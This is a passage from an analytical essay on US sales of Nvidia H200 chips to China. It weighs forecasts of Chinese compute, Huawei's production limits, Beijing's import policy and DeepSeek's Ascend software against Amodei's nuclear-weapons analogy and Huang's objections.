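CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would make 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026 and calculated that the full quota would be more than twice that. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* used a similar comparison to conclude that the quota would raise China's processing power by over 250% from its projected baseline for the year.

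Those forecasts of Chinese production now look too low. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei alone would make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s during the year. Since an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, the full quota would roughly match Huawei's output and double the supply of new chips, whereas the earlier forecasts implied it would more than triple the supply. By memory bandwidth, the quota is only slightly larger than Huawei's output, at about 4.3 million terabytes a second against 3.9 million.

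McGuire, CNAS and the Institute for Progress all argue against large sales, and a low forecast of Chinese production helps their case. But McGuire deliberately used high estimates for Huawei to avoid overstating the effect of exports. He assumed 1 million or 2 million Huawei chips in 2026, depending on the scenario, and Epoch AI's later figure of 1.5 million is halfway between.

The boost also looks smaller when compared with the chips China already has. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the full quota would have increased that total by 45%.

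Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one, according to Epoch AI's count from customs records and production data. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one. If China suddenly had 45% more compute, seven to one would fall to just under five to one, and nine to one would fall to about six to one. McGuire's 3 million chips would reduce the seven-to-one ratio to less than three to one.

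If AI keeps improving as though compute grew twelvefold a year, the full quota would shorten China's lag by almost two months, and 3 million chips would shorten it by more than four. A two-month gain would be modest for China unless it came during the period of very rapid progress that Amodei expects.

The quota could have a larger effect on how many people Chinese companies can serve. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s could theoretically let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported having. A company short of compute for research, such as Alibaba, could also move customers to the H200s and use its older chips for experiments.

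### What limits Huawei's production

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, so making 1.5 million in 2026 would nearly double its output. The chips' total computing power would grow more slowly, because a 950 has only about two-thirds the computing power of a 910C. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% of that computing power, or 6% at the extremes of the estimates.

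One reason is that export controls keep Chinese factories from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter with its best mass-production process, while the process TSMC uses for Rubin fits 224 million.

Huawei could make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone-chip dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies made with the same process would. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters, and about 18% of dies that size would work at the same defect rate. About 35% would work at 400 square millimeters, the size Huawei chose for the 950. The smaller dies help explain why the 950 is slower than the older 910C.

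TSMC made many of the dies for Huawei's 910C. Huawei appears to have obtained nearly 3 million of them through another company, Sophgo, before researchers discovered the scheme in late 2024. The 950 depends much more on SMIC.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, was an even tighter limit in 2026. It consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects those stacks to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million Ascend chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 are 950PRs with slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. The estimate of smuggled HBM is largely guesswork, since Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

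China's own HBM production is growing quickly from a low base. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, to increase the wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, if it had only Chinese HBM, would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than it makes in 2026 using foreign and slower memory. Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million by then.

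In September 2026, Huawei announced a faster schedule for its next chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

### Networking, power and age

Counting H100-equivalents leaves out much of what makes a data center useful. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the measure but warns against relying on operations per second alone. Connections between chips also matter, because many leading models consist of specialized parts that are spread across dozens of chips and have to exchange data for every token. An ordinary H200 system joins eight chips by Nvidia's fastest links, while a Blackwell rack joins 72.

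Nvidia advertises that a Blackwell chip in such a rack runs models up to 30 times as fast as an H200. The Institute for Progress attributed a factor of 2 to 4-bit calculation, which developers were not yet using on a large scale, and a factor of 3.5 to the connections. It divided out both factors, then divided by another 2.5 because Blackwell chips cost more, which left Blackwell with only 1.7 times the H200's performance per dollar.

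But the correction for networking assumes that Chinese engineers could join far more than eight H200s with fast links. Nvidia once advertised such a system but no longer seems to sell it. Industry experts told the institute that without it, running a large frontier model at normal speeds would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s. In training, where those links matter less, the penalty would be about 50%.

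Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by building larger systems, including one planned for late 2026 that joins 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can't connect every pair of chips at full speed, so performance depends on software that keeps most of the traffic between neighboring chips. Epoch AI says Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well this works.

Electricity supply would be less of an obstacle to using H200s in China than in America. The full quota would fill about 111,000 eight-chip servers, each drawing up to 10.2 kilowatts, so together they would need up to 1.1 gigawatts before cooling. That is about four times the capacity of the AI buildings at Huawei's Horinger site, but a tiny fraction of the generating capacity China adds in a year. H200s would also use electricity more efficiently than the chips they joined. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply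 about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while an H200 server needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

H200s lose value as they age because world AI computing capacity keeps growing. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The full quota of H200s would have been about 4% of the world total at the end of 2025 but little more than 1% a year later. In January 2026, CNAS described the quota as twice the capacity of the world's largest data center. By November, SpaceX's Colossus 2 had more capacity than the full quota.

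The Institute for Progress found that developers had used each recent generation of chips to train frontier models for about four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on the H200's generation. But Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year, which may shorten that period. If 4-bit training succeeds, an H200 cluster would deliver a fifth as much training compute per dollar as one built with B300s.

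CNAS acknowledges that America's lead would widen again if exports stayed fixed while American computing power kept tripling every year, but it is more worried that Washington would apply the same policy to Blackwell chips. The Institute for Progress expected about 3.1 million Blackwell chips to be in use by the end of 2025. If 85% were in the United States, the same 50% cap would have allowed China about 1.3 million, equal in computing power to 3 million H200s.

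## Whether sales would keep China on American technology

Estimates of how much H200 sales would add to China's computing power usually assume that Chinese chipmakers would sell as many chips as before, while Huang's argument assumes they would sell fewer. According to ABC News, he argued in written remarks to Congress in December 2026 that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. If he is right, allowing sales should slow that industry down.

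### Added chips and displaced chips

A simple example with invented numbers shows when each assumption holds. In it, Chinese factories can make 100,000 AI chips a year, Nvidia offers China another 50,000, and all the chips are equally powerful.

Suppose that Chinese buyers want 200,000 chips and Chinese makers can produce 100,000. Importing 50,000 American chips would raise China's total by half, to 150,000. That is still fewer than buyers want, so Huawei and other Chinese makers would still sell everything they produce.

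Now suppose that buyers want only 80,000 chips. Without imports, Chinese makers sell 80,000 and leave a fifth of their capacity idle. With imports, buyers prefer Nvidia, so they take all 50,000 of its chips and only 30,000 Chinese ones. China gets 80,000 chips in both cases, but imports cut its own makers' sales by more than 60% and leave them less money to expand. If they add one chip of yearly capacity for every two they sell, they can make 140,000 the next year without imports but only 115,000 with them.

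The real market could also be somewhere in between. If Nvidia sells M chips and a fraction d of them replace Chinese chips, Chinese makers lose dM sales and China's total grows by (1 − d)M chips. For a given number of chips sold, the more sales Nvidia takes from Chinese makers such as Huawei, the less it adds to China's compute.

Amodei's fear that sales will give China more compute in the next few years depends on d being low. Huang's case that sales would hold Huawei back depends on d being high, but his point about developers can hold even if d is low. In the shortage example, a third of China's new chips would come from Nvidia, so many programmers would still write for CUDA. But America would get that influence by giving China 50% more new chips, a drawback that Patel kept asking Huang to acknowledge.

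The Chinese government can also choose d. If it admits only enough foreign chips to cover what Chinese makers cannot supply, imports displace no Chinese chips, however good the imports are. In the shortage example, it could admit up to 100,000 chips this year. Chinese capacity would grow to 150,000 next year, so it could admit 50,000. The year after that, Chinese makers could meet all the demand, and Nvidia would sell nothing.

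Imports can still hurt Chinese chipmakers during a shortage by lowering the prices they can charge or making investors doubt future demand. A government can offset both effects with subsidies and guaranteed orders, and Beijing is providing large subsidies.

Most of the evidence from 2026 points to a shortage, since Huawei could not meet demand at home and buyers paid smugglers well above the normal price. In those conditions, d would have been close to zero.

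### What Beijing did when Washington offered chips

Washington has twice reopened sales of an Nvidia chip, and Beijing resisted both times.

After the H20 came back on sale in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told technology companies not to buy it, as Ma wrote that October, and sales almost disappeared. Chinese companies are unlikely to have lost interest in the chip within a few months, so the government probably overruled them.

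Beijing gave up less by refusing the H20 than it would have by refusing a stronger chip. The H20 is useful mainly for inference, which Chinese chips can also do fairly well, so it was more likely than the H200 to take sales from Huawei. Refusing it may also have helped Beijing bargain for a stronger chip, since Washington offered the H200 before the end of the year.

China did not welcome that offer either. The week the American rule took effect, Chinese officials reportedly told customs agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country, according to American Bazaar. The Associated Press reported in June, in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), that by the time Trump agreed to the sales, Beijing had switched to encouraging the use of Chinese chips. Onlookers mobbed Huang when he visited Beijing during Trump's summit with Xi in May, but his popularity had not led to many sales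 of advanced chips.

Beijing restricted imports of the H200 but later let some in. Chinese companies needed its approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allowed, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data-center products, including H200s, to China in its fiscal third quarter, which ended in October.

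That is a little over 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter, and about half of the $4.6 billion that the much weaker H20 earned in the quarter when Washington halted its sale. If the chips cost an average of $30,000 each, which is an assumption, Nvidia shipped about 80,000 of them, less than a tenth of what the American quota would have allowed.

The low total is consistent with Beijing admitting foreign chips only where it needs them. But each sale also needed an American license, and Nvidia was short of chips for its other customers, so Beijing's policy may not have been the only cause.

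The government has been more direct with data centers it helps fund. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign ones. The rule does little to raise Huawei's total sales during a shortage, when Huawei can sell its chips anyway. But it guarantees Huawei customers when the shortage ends, and it makes engineers at those data centers learn Huawei's software.

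In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China. It forecast $130 billion of revenue for the following quarter and assumed none from data-center computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This was the second time in 20 months that Chinese buyers had lost access to a legal Nvidia chip. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that the American government eases chip controls "for a while, then revokes the licenses." This time the government had approved the shipments and Nvidia itself stopped them, but the effect on a company planning a data center is much the same.

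### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Huang says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95% before the export controls to zero by October 2025, but the market research firm IDC puts it at 34% for the first half of 2026. The table combines shares from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) with shares for smaller companies from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026).

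| Maker | Share of data-center AI chips, China, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% (678,000 chips) |
| Huawei | 28% (572,000 chips) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| All others | 19% |

Huang's zero and IDC's 34% probably measure different things, since Huang was talking about Nvidia's own business in China and IDC was counting chips shipped there. IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted or whether Washington had banned their sale to China, as it has with the B200 and B300. Nvidia was having little success selling the H200 in those months, so licensed H200 sales are unlikely to explain 678,000 chips. Smugglers may have brought in some of them. If IDC missed many of the restricted chips that Nanos and colleagues believe reached China, Nvidia's share is higher than 34%.

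The trend in chip shipments is clearer than the exact numbers. IDC found that Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, which implies a drop of more than 500,000 chips from about 1.2 million. Huawei had shipped somewhat more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025, so its shipments rose by fewer than 300,000. Huawei grew quickly, as Huang warned it would, but it replaced only about half of what Nvidia lost. Other Chinese companies may have filled some of the gap, since nine of the 11 that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before.

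We would expect this pattern in a shortage. If Huawei had lacked buyers rather than production capacity, it could have filled much more of the gap. The ban also may not have caused Huawei's growth, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere.

Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of the market. This fits IDC's figures, in which the five named Chinese companies have 47% and some smaller ones share the rest. None of these figures measures the computing power each company supplied. An H20 calculates about a fifth as fast as Huawei's 910C, while a B300 calculates three times as fast as the 910C, so Nvidia's share of China's new compute could be well below or well above 34%.

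### What has moved to Huawei's chips

Huang's argument depends more on the software people write for the chips than on the number of chips. The best evidence about that software comes from DeepSeek. Huang said a DeepSeek release on Huawei's chips would be a horrible outcome for America.

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek was already handling a lot of customer traffic on Ascend 950 hardware. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged 98,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The median wait for the first token of an answer was 0.277 seconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

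The wait was short partly because DeepSeek had already processed most of the text in those requests, for example in earlier turns of the same conversation, and had saved the results, so it had to process only the new part. The writing speed is better evidence, because even with saved results, DeepSeek must still fetch the model from memory for each new token.

The chips were 950DTs, Huawei's version with faster memory. 连 (2026) reported in a Chinese financial newspaper, in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, that DeepSeek calculated each chip earned 118 yuan (about $18) an hour before costs, at its off-peak prices. DeepSeek chose which two hours of data to publish, but the figures suggest that it is running a real commercial service on the chips.

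In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, Chu (2026) quotes an expert, Liu Dingding, who pointed out that companies had tuned most inference software for CUDA. Adapting it to Ascend was slow and expensive, and every team had to solve many of the same problems. DeepSeek has now published its solutions as code that other companies can use for free.

DeepSeek had already released many of the underlying tools on September 30, including DeepGEMM for multiplying large tables of numbers, DeepEP for moving data between chips, and FlashMLA for attention. Software of this kind makes CUDA hard to leave. It also released Ascend support for TileLang, a language for writing kernels. A programmer describes the calculation in blocks, and a compiler turns the description into instructions for a particular chip, so programmers have less work to redo when they switch chips.

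In the SemiAnalysis article *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) explain why Huawei and DeepSeek need each other. Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to show that its chips work, and DeepSeek cannot buy all the compute it needs. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

That is a forecast, and Huawei's hardware still creates extra work. Shan and Patel found that Huawei sells many variants of the 950, with different numbers of working processor cores and different amounts of memory, because only some of the parts it makes meet the full specification. Nvidia sorts its chips by processor quality but not by memory quality. A kernel that runs well on one variant of the 950 may need more tuning for another.

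The code DeepSeek released in December still supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a company in another country could run the model on either Nvidia or Huawei hardware. Huang described a worse outcome to Patel, in which Chinese models run well only on Chinese chips. But a developer that maintains both versions can move to Huawei much more easily the next time Washington cuts off supplies.

Training has moved less, and Li found that Nvidia still dominates the training of frontier models in China. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Global Times that switching hardware for training is difficult because thousands or even tens of thousands of chips have to work together for months, and a company that switches has to adapt its software and keep data moving efficiently between the chips. He thought that Chinese companies could keep their current services going for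 another six to 12 months with the H20s and H200s they already had, but that training their next flagship models would be harder.

Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper and often argues that American controls will fail. Chen's admission about training does not support that argument, so the admission is more credible than his prediction that Chinese chips will spread.

Huawei is trying to solve the problem. It designed its new cloud service to keep a training run going for 40 days and to recover from a failure within 10 minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). This is Huawei's description of its own product, and a frontier model trained entirely on Ascend chips would be much stronger evidence.

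If Chinese companies keep training models on Nvidia's chips and serving customers on Huawei's, Nvidia could lose the larger part of the market, since inference now takes more compute than training. It would keep the training market, where Chinese developers find its chips hardest to replace. Washington would want roughly the opposite if its main aim were to slow China's best models.

Huang is right that America benefits when Chinese engineers work on Nvidia's platform. The investor Kai-Fu Lee recalled that Huang had visited DeepSeek and asked its young engineers for technical advice, and that they suggested design changes to address a bottleneck in how Nvidia's chips moved data. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) reports the story and places the visit around 2024. A person close to DeepSeek told the same outlet that working closely with Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese chips was one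 of the company's priorities for 2026, so Huawei is now getting the kind of help that Nvidia used to get.

### Huawei's business outside China

Huang's larger fear is that Huawei will use its home market as a base for supplying the rest of the world. By early December 2026, the company had announced plans and offers in several countries but had no known large sales of AI chips abroad.

In June, Huawei's cloud chief for Latin America told Patrick (2026) that the company was only considering whether to install Ascend chips in the region (*Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Wang (2026) reports in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that in September Malaysia was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for a $494 million government AI project but had not announced a supplier. The number of chips was unclear.

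*Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by the Deccan Chronicle, shows that Huawei had sold little to other governments by then. If Malaysia goes ahead with the project, it will be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was also competing to build a data center for Egypt's government, and the Trump administration was preparing a rival offer.

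Huawei has begun renting computing power to foreign customers, which lets it reach them without exporting chips. In November, it and several partners opened a cluster of Ascend 950DT chips in a coastal city in southern China for customers abroad. The project cost about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Nvidia's data-center business earns that much in about three hours. On November 30, Huawei also opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China.

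Renting out Ascend chips might still spread Huawei's software, because a foreign company that trains a model on them has to learn Huawei's tools. But a company that only pays for answers from a Chinese model doesn't have to program the chips, and it can switch to another provider without rewriting much code. Such sales give China influence through its models more than through its chips.

Huawei probably exports so little mainly because of the chip shortage in China. If H200s met some of the Chinese demand, Huawei would have more chips left to sell in Malaysia or Egypt. In the example where Chinese buyers want only 80,000 chips, Chinese makers lose 50,000 sales to Nvidia, but they could try to sell those chips abroad. Sales to China might help Huawei expand into the markets that Huang wants to keep American.

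Huang could reply that foreign customers don't yet want Ascend chips, and that Huawei needs the experience of serving China first. That may be true for buyers who can get all the Nvidia chips they want. But a government that worries about depending on Washington may find a somewhat slower chip good enough. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to start selling a new chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027 and wants to compete with Nvidia worldwide.

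### Did the controls make China want its own chips?

Huang blames export controls for China's push to replace American chips. Amodei thinks China would have tried to replace them even without the controls. The history supports each of them on a different point.

China's government wanted a domestic chip industry long before Washington restricted Nvidia's sales in 2022. In 2014 it published a national plan for integrated circuits and set up a large investment fund to carry it out. Its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. That plan covered much more than AI chips, but it shows that Beijing had already decided to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

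Chinese accounts often start later. 凤凰网's article on DeepSeek begins in May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. Many Chinese technology companies then first realized they could suddenly lose access to a chip or an operating system. That was before the AI chip controls, which seems to support Amodei, but an American restriction still prompted the realization, which is closer to what Huang says.

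Huang's best evidence is the 95% market share. If Nvidia had that much of the market until 2022, Chinese companies had spent eight years buying American chips despite their government's plans. They had no strong reason to accept a worse chip and rewrite their software until the controls gave them one.

Nvidia's dominance in 2022 came partly from an earlier American restriction. In 2020, Washington stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chip designs, which cut Nvidia's most capable Chinese rival off from the best factories. The figure is therefore not a fair measure of what free competition would have produced.

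It seems most likely that Beijing already wanted to end its reliance on American chips and that the controls persuaded Chinese companies to cooperate. If so, Huang could be right that the controls were a mistake in 2022 and still be wrong that lifting them would bring the customers back. By 2026, companies had begun to adapt their software, Chinese makers had more chips to sell, and the government could block imports whenever it wanted.

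Huang can fairly object that nobody has tested a policy of steady sales. Washington banned the H20 before offering it, and offered the H200 with a 25% charge, a cap on quantity and no promise that sales would continue. Chinese companies had good reason not to depend on either chip. A reliable supply over five or ten years might have kept more of them on CUDA. But such a policy would require American politicians to make a promise that lasted through several elections, and Beijing would have to believe it.

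Chinese experts quoted in the state press agree with Huang about the effect of the controls. Chen told Global Times almost exactly what Huang tells Congress, that the long-term risk for Nvidia is that developers will put their effort into Chinese hardware and weaken the advantage CUDA gives the company. China and Nvidia both want Washington to relax the rules, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But DeepSeek's published code shows that at least one leading developer is already putting effort into Chinese hardware.

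China's Commerce Ministry complained in November 2026 that new American restrictions undermined market rules and disrupted the global chip supply chain. Meanwhile, Chinese companies still needed their own government's permission to buy the American chips that the restrictions allowed. Both positions make sense if Beijing wants to use American chips while its own are scarce and to stop needing them as soon as it can.

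## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

In Amodei's comparison, the nuclear weapon stands for the AI chip, North Korea for China, Boeing's casings for Nvidia's share of the technology, and the boast about the casings for the claim that America is winning. Some of these parallels are much closer than others, but his objection to the sales does not depend on all of them.

### Matching the parts

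One nuclear warhead can destroy a city. An H200 can run a chatbot, but the dangers Amodei describes would take hundreds of thousands of chips or more, along with electricity, engineers and a model worth running. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* suggested that a single GPU is "like 0.001% of an atomic bomb factory". At that rate, 100,000 chips would make a whole factory. The figure isn't serious, but a factory is a better comparison than a bomb because its owner can make many different things in it and can expand it to make more.

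The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, that AI had more in common with electricity or the internal combustion engine than with any single weapon, because armies would use it for so many purposes. If so, a country's strength will depend on how well it uses AI as well as on how many chips it has, much as Ding argues. Amodei could answer that AI, unlike an engine, may be able to design better versions of itself. If it takes over AI research, it could change the balance of power much faster than electricity did.

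In one respect AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Unlike a warhead, a trained model is a file that its developer can copy at almost no cost, publish or lose to a thief. Running each copy still requires chips, which is one reason Amodei wants to control them.

North Korea is a poor match for China. North Korea is small, isolated and under heavy sanctions, so selling it anything of military value would shock most people. China is the world's second-largest economy and one of America's biggest trading partners. It first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and its AI models are months behind America's. China's government has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and in September 2026 it dismissed Amodei's slowdown plan as a Cold War script.

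Selling a nuclear weapon to a country that has none creates a new nuclear power. China already has both nuclear weapons and advanced AI, so selling it chips can only add to what it has. A country that can already retaliate after any attack gains little from another warhead, but more chips can always train a better model or run more copies of it. Each extra chip does help less than the one before. In a hypothetical example from Amodei, a developer has to spend ten times as much to raise a model's score from 40% to 60%.

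North Korea already has nuclear weapons. It first tested one in 2006 and, by most estimates, has since built several dozen. Selling it nuclear weapons, as in Amodei's comparison, would therefore give a dangerous country more of something it can already make, which is closer to the Chinese case than it first appears.

The comparison to casings fits badly, because a casing adds nothing to the explosion. In a Chinese data center full of H200s, Nvidia's chips do all the calculating, while China supplies the electricity, buildings, models and applications. America would be selling one of Huang's five layers, but a vital one. This makes the sale more serious than selling casings, and it also gives America more influence over the buyer than a casing maker could have, which is Huang's point.

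Whether the boast is empty depends on what America is trying to win. Selling to China counts as winning if the goal is to sell chips, but it helps the side that is behind if the goal is to have the most capable AI. American officials say that success in selling chips leads to success in AI. In a December 16, 2025 interview published by Hewitt (2025) as *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI*, Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called the H200 a "lagging" chip and said that selling it would take revenue from Huawei and keep several hundred thousand Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software.

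Sacks predicted what sales would cause, and Amodei's joke about casings does not refute that prediction. Amodei only assumes that supplying part of the hardware brings no influence worth having. But Sacks also expected Beijing to keep the chips out, because it "sees the same thing that we do". A plan to make China dependent is unlikely to work if the Chinese government understands it and can block the chips.

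### The argument without the bomb

Amodei's nuclear comparison was about selling, and about bragging over the sale. The claim that a supplier's profit or pride cannot justify a dangerous sale is easy to confuse with the claim that AI chips are as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Bloomberg reported that he had compared AI chips to nuclear weapons, which suggests the claim about danger. In the same Davos interview, he said he was criticizing "this particular policy" and not any particular people, according to IBTimes UK.

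The claim about profit and pride can be true even if chips are much less dangerous than bombs. A company that sold guided missiles, or even ordinary explosives, to a hostile government could not excuse the sale by pointing out that its name was on them. Patel took this more modest position when he told Huang that compute "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind".

However, the argument is weaker if the comparison is to something less dangerous than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons could do so much harm that nobody needs to ask what the seller gets in return. With anything less dangerous, people have to weigh the harm against the benefit, so the comparison no longer settles whether to sell.

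The example of displaced chips can show what they would have to weigh. If a fraction d of Nvidia's chips replace Chinese ones, each chip sold adds only 1 − d chips to China's total. Suppose that each chip sold brings America a benefit b, including any harm to Huawei, and that each chip added to China's total does America harm h. The sale is worthwhile only if

b > (1 − d) × h

If nine in ten American chips sold to China replace Chinese ones, the benefit of a sale has to exceed only a tenth of the harm from an added chip. If none do, it has to exceed all of that harm. An added nuclear weapon would do so much harm that selling one would be wrong even if 99 in 100 replaced weapons the buyer would otherwise have had. For an H200 chip, reasonable people disagree about the benefit of a sale, the harm from an added chip, and the share of sales that replace Chinese chips. The harm per chip would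 also vary, since a developer just short of what it needs for a large training run gains more from the last few thousand chips.

To reject the sales without relying on the nuclear comparison, Amodei therefore has to show that they would add substantially to China's compute, that China's government would use that compute in harmful ways, and that America would get little in return. In his joke, America gets profit for Boeing and a chance to boast. Huang says it would get lasting influence over the technology that the whole world uses. If Huang is right, Amodei could still be right to oppose the sales, but he would have to argue that the danger is worse than the loss of influence.

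### "Lunacy" and "stupid"

Huang disliked nuclear comparisons well before Davos. "Everybody needs AI. Nobody needs atomic bombs," he said on the technology podcast BG2, as quoted in StationLM's *BG2Pod with Brad Gerstner and Bill Gurley*. The quotation appears to come from a September 2025 interview, which The Singju Post's *The Future of AI Computing* (2025) transcribes. A month before Davos, Sacks also told Hewitt that people had been comparing AI to nuclear weapons for a couple of years, and called the analogy "highly overstretched".

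Huang did not respond to Amodei's version in January, and Nvidia does not seem to have answered it publicly that month. It did not come up in Huang's conversation with Fink the day after Amodei's interview. Sacks also spoke in Davos that day and called the pessimism of AI "doomers" a "self-inflicted injury" for the United States, according to Fortune (2026), but he was criticizing fear of AI in general.

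Huang answered the comparison directly in April, when Patel raised it. Patel had said at the start that he didn't know whether selling chips to China was good and that he liked to play devil's advocate. After Patel described the missile casings, Huang replied, "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy."

Patel then compared AI compute to enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses. He said America still doesn't want to send uranium to other countries. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and "an illogical analogy", but he didn't say what was wrong with it. Patel asked how compute could not be a weapon if it could run a model that broke into all American software. Huang answered that researchers and governments should talk to one another to make sure people don't use the technology that way, and that America should stay ahead.

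Governments negotiate over weapons and try to stay ahead in them, so neither suggestion is a reason to think that AI isn't a weapon. Huang's proposal that America and China agree on what not to use AI for resembles arms control, although he wants the agreement without restrictions on supply.

Huang's next objection was better. He said that if chips are dangerous because they help to run dangerous models, Patel "might as well say it to microprocessors and DRAMs" (DRAM is ordinary computer memory), or to electricity. Almost everything in a modern economy helps an army in some way, so someone who wants to restrict chips needs a reason for not restricting the rest.

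Patel replied that America does restrict the machinery for making the most advanced DRAM, and Huang said that America rightly sells China a lot of memory and processors. Both statements are true, and they suggest where America might draw the line. Washington allows sales of ordinary memory, which Chinese companies make in large amounts, but has restricted high-bandwidth memory since late 2024 because AI chips need it and China is short of it. Withholding electricity would be pointless, because China has plenty. A restriction makes most sense for a product that the buyer badly needs, cannot yet make enough of and cannot easily get elsewhere. In 2026 AI chips met the first two conditions, but the third held less well because China could get some chips through smuggling and use others remotely.

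Huang gave his most specific answer when Patel returned to uranium near the end of the exchange. He said Nvidia's product is not uranium but "a chip that they can make themselves."

A month later, Huang spoke to a Stanford University class on computing systems. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "There are a billion people with Nvidia GPUs." He said he recommended them to the students, his children and people he loves, "but I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody." He called the analogy "stupid" and said people who start from it "can't finish the rest of the thoughts."

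Huang also objects to the comparison's effect on Americans. He told Patel that if they come to see AI as "somehow a nuclear bomb", they will hate and fear it, and the country will be slower to use it. He compared this to frightening students away from radiology by telling them that computers will read all the scans. He may be right about the effect, but a frightening comparison can still be accurate, and some fears, such as the fear of nuclear war, are justified.

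### Whether everyday use makes chips safe

Huang's answer at Stanford refutes the literal claim that a GPU is like an atomic bomb. People use GPUs for games, medical research and schoolwork, but nobody has a peaceful use for a bomb at home. Any sensible policy on chip sales has to allow for these uses of GPUs.

But owning one GPU is different from owning a hundred thousand, as a government or company might. Most of the billion people Huang mentioned use graphics chips in ordinary computers, and none of them could train a frontier model at home. Farmers buy ammonium nitrate as fertilizer, but governments still watch for unfamiliar buyers who want tons of it, because it can also make a large bomb. The danger of AI chips also depends on how many someone buys and what they do with them.

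Sacks made a stronger version of the everyday argument. He told Hewitt that AI is first and foremost a consumer technology and that "the best AI models are ones that you can use for yourself." By this reasoning, if the most powerful AI is on everybody's phone, it can hardly be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, because people would have noticed the danger by now. Sacks still acknowledged that armies could use AI.

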